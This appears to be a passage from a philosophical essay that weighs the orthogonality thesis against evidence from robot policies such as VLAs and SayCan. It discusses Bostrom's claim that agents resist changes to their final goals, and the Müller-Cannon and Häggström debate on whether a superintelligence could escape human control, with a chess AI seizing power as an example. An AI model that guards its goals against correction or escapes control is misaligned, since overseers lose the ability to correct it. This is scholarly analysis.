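Armstrong points out that some people would do almost anything at gunpoint. They would put great effort and undiminished intelligence into widely varying orders, but their final goal would always be to avoid getting shot. Employees who take on one assignment after another for a salary are in a milder version of this position. A robot that follows many instructions could therefore have a single fixed goal behind them all.

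Armstrong uses the example to support the thesis. If a programmer combined the gunman and the victim into one AI, the whole system would pursue whatever the gunman part wanted. The final goal therefore depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. A robot and the person instructing it might together have the goal of a clean kitchen, even if the robot alone does not.

Final goals also tend to be stable. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them, but that it changes its instrumental goals freely as circumstances change. When a person changes a robot's instruction from the plate to the sink, the policy receives different words with the next camera images and doesn't resist the change. This is only weak evidence that the instruction is an instrumental goal, or no goal at all, because a policy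 that can't reason about its future instructions couldn't protect a goal even if it had one.

Armstrong also offers an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Some instructions count as goals by this test, such as the chores π0.5 does in unfamiliar homes. The LIBERO policies that failed when someone moved the objects do much worse on it.

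### One fixed disposition

An imitation-trained policy can be described more simply as a fixed rule for making the movement a demonstrator would have made in the same scene after hearing the same instruction. The instruction is one of the rule's inputs, like a number typed into a calculator.

Rajcic and Søgaard would doubt that there is an objective fact about which description is right. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits a system. In their example, a mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same run fits all three. Similarly, "get the milk into the basket" and "do what people did when asked for milk" predict the same movements in most trials.

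However, the two descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions. If π0.7's quality labels work as intended, a prompt for quality 1 should make the robot fold a shirt badly. This would be odd for an agent whose goal is a folded shirt, but expected of an imitator. Fetching the ketchup when asked for milk also fits imitation better, since people fetched the ketchup in that scene. The fixed disposition is therefore probably the better description of current policies, though the two descriptions differ less as policies get better at following instructions.

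A disposition to imitate may not be a goal either. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents with goals, while systems trained only to produce correct outputs are not. Reinforcement learning can make an action that brings no immediate reward more likely because it leads to a situation where a reward is available. Imitation learning rewards only matching the demonstrator, so it is not sensitive to what an action is good for.

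Butlin considers a system that learns by imitation to copy a reinforcement learner perfectly, and concludes that the copy still isn't an agent, because agency depends on a system's history. π0.7 is in a similar position, since it learned partly from recordings of the company's specialist policies. Butlin does not discuss robot policies, but his criterion seems to imply that the specialists have goals and π0.7 does not, even when they fold shirts equally well.

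That is a strange result, because no test of the robots' present behaviour could reveal the difference. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung prefers a looser notion, on which attributing a goal to a system is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. An instruction might count as a goal in that sense, at least while the robot is following it. If Butlin is right, though, these robots have "competence without a fixed goal" only because they have no goals at all. The thesis would then not apply to them, because they would not combine intelligence with a final goal.

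### Possible goals and likely ones

No robot policy accepts close to the full range of goals that Bostrom had in mind. The tasks a policy can do depend on its training data, and nearly all of that data shows people getting robots to do things that people want done. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. But a skill can be used for purposes other than the one it was learned for, as when π0.7 put food back in the fridge.

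Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that one robot's failure, such as being unable to stop fetching ketchup, is not a counterexample. Yudkowsky explains in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the thesis requires at least one possible agent for each goal, and does not require every architecture to suit every goal. A single robot that combined the same competence with different goals would, however, support the thesis.

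This reply is correct, but it also means that a success gives the thesis only limited support. The controversial part of the thesis concerns very intelligent agents, and hardly anyone doubts that a simple machine can serve many ends. Dung argues that undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The robot experiments haven't shown this. When policies failed to separate a skill from its usual task, a few extra demonstrations or a different training method often helped, which suggests that the training caused the failure.

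Which goals are possible and which goals training tends to produce are separate questions, but writers on the orthogonality thesis sometimes blur them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises this ambiguity, including in Armstrong's paper. Armstrong first claims that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, then that intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals, which sounds more like a prediction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly and that selection favours some goals over others. Even if that is true, the disfavoured goals could still be possible.

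Robots provide much better evidence about what training produces than about which final goals a superintelligent system could have. For example, training can produce policies that depend more on the scene than on the words of the instruction, which is useful for anyone building robots to know. But a policy's tendency to repeat a chore does not show which final goals are possible for a superintelligent system.

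### A separate planner or a single network

SayCan supports the inference from robots better than a VLA does, because its developers could change or check the planner separately. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes a similar arrangement, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals stored as readable text in ordinary language, so someone can change a goal by editing the text.

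But SayCan's designers built in the separation between instructions and skills, so its success is close to Armstrong's trivial case. A VLA, a single network that learns both together, gives more informative evidence, though the evidence is messier and its failures are harder to diagnose than SayCan's. Its design doesn't guarantee that a grasp learned while clearing dishes will be available for throwing them away, so a VLA that manages this has learned something reusable.

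*Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of an argument by a writer called Beren, suggests a reason for the mixed results. Full generality takes too many resources, so complete separation of goals from abilities is one end of a trade-off, and architectures fall at different points along it. A system can handle recurring patterns more efficiently by learning them directly. If a robot always puts ketchup in a basket, learning that routine takes fewer resources than learning to put any object anywhere.

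### The kind of intelligence that risk arguments need

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is best known as a premise in arguments that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise the standard argument as combining this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

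Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the orthogonality thesis and in the claim that superintelligence could escape human control. In the thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. In the claim about escaping control, it has to mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program that decides to seize the world's electricity must already have stepped outside the game, so they ask why it wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess was worth it.

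Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it will judge this by its current goal, and switching would normally mean fewer paperclips. It would switch in special cases, such as if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI changed its goal. Dung makes a similar distinction between being able to reason about morality and being motivated by it.

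This reply is convincing for an agent that already has a stable final goal. Häggström concedes that it is slightly circular to assume such goals are possible, and that the reply would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. Bostrom had already considered that case, suggesting that an agent might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp those truths.

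Evidence from robot policies can't settle this dispute. A VLA that puts dishes in the trash on request resembles the foot soldier but is more limited, since a real soldier also plans. Both sides already accept that instrumental intelligence can serve many goals, so this example supports neither. A planner that declines a dangerous instruction is slightly more like the general, because it weighs the order against something else. But developers train and test models for safety, so a refusal is not evidence that the planner reached a better goal by reflection.
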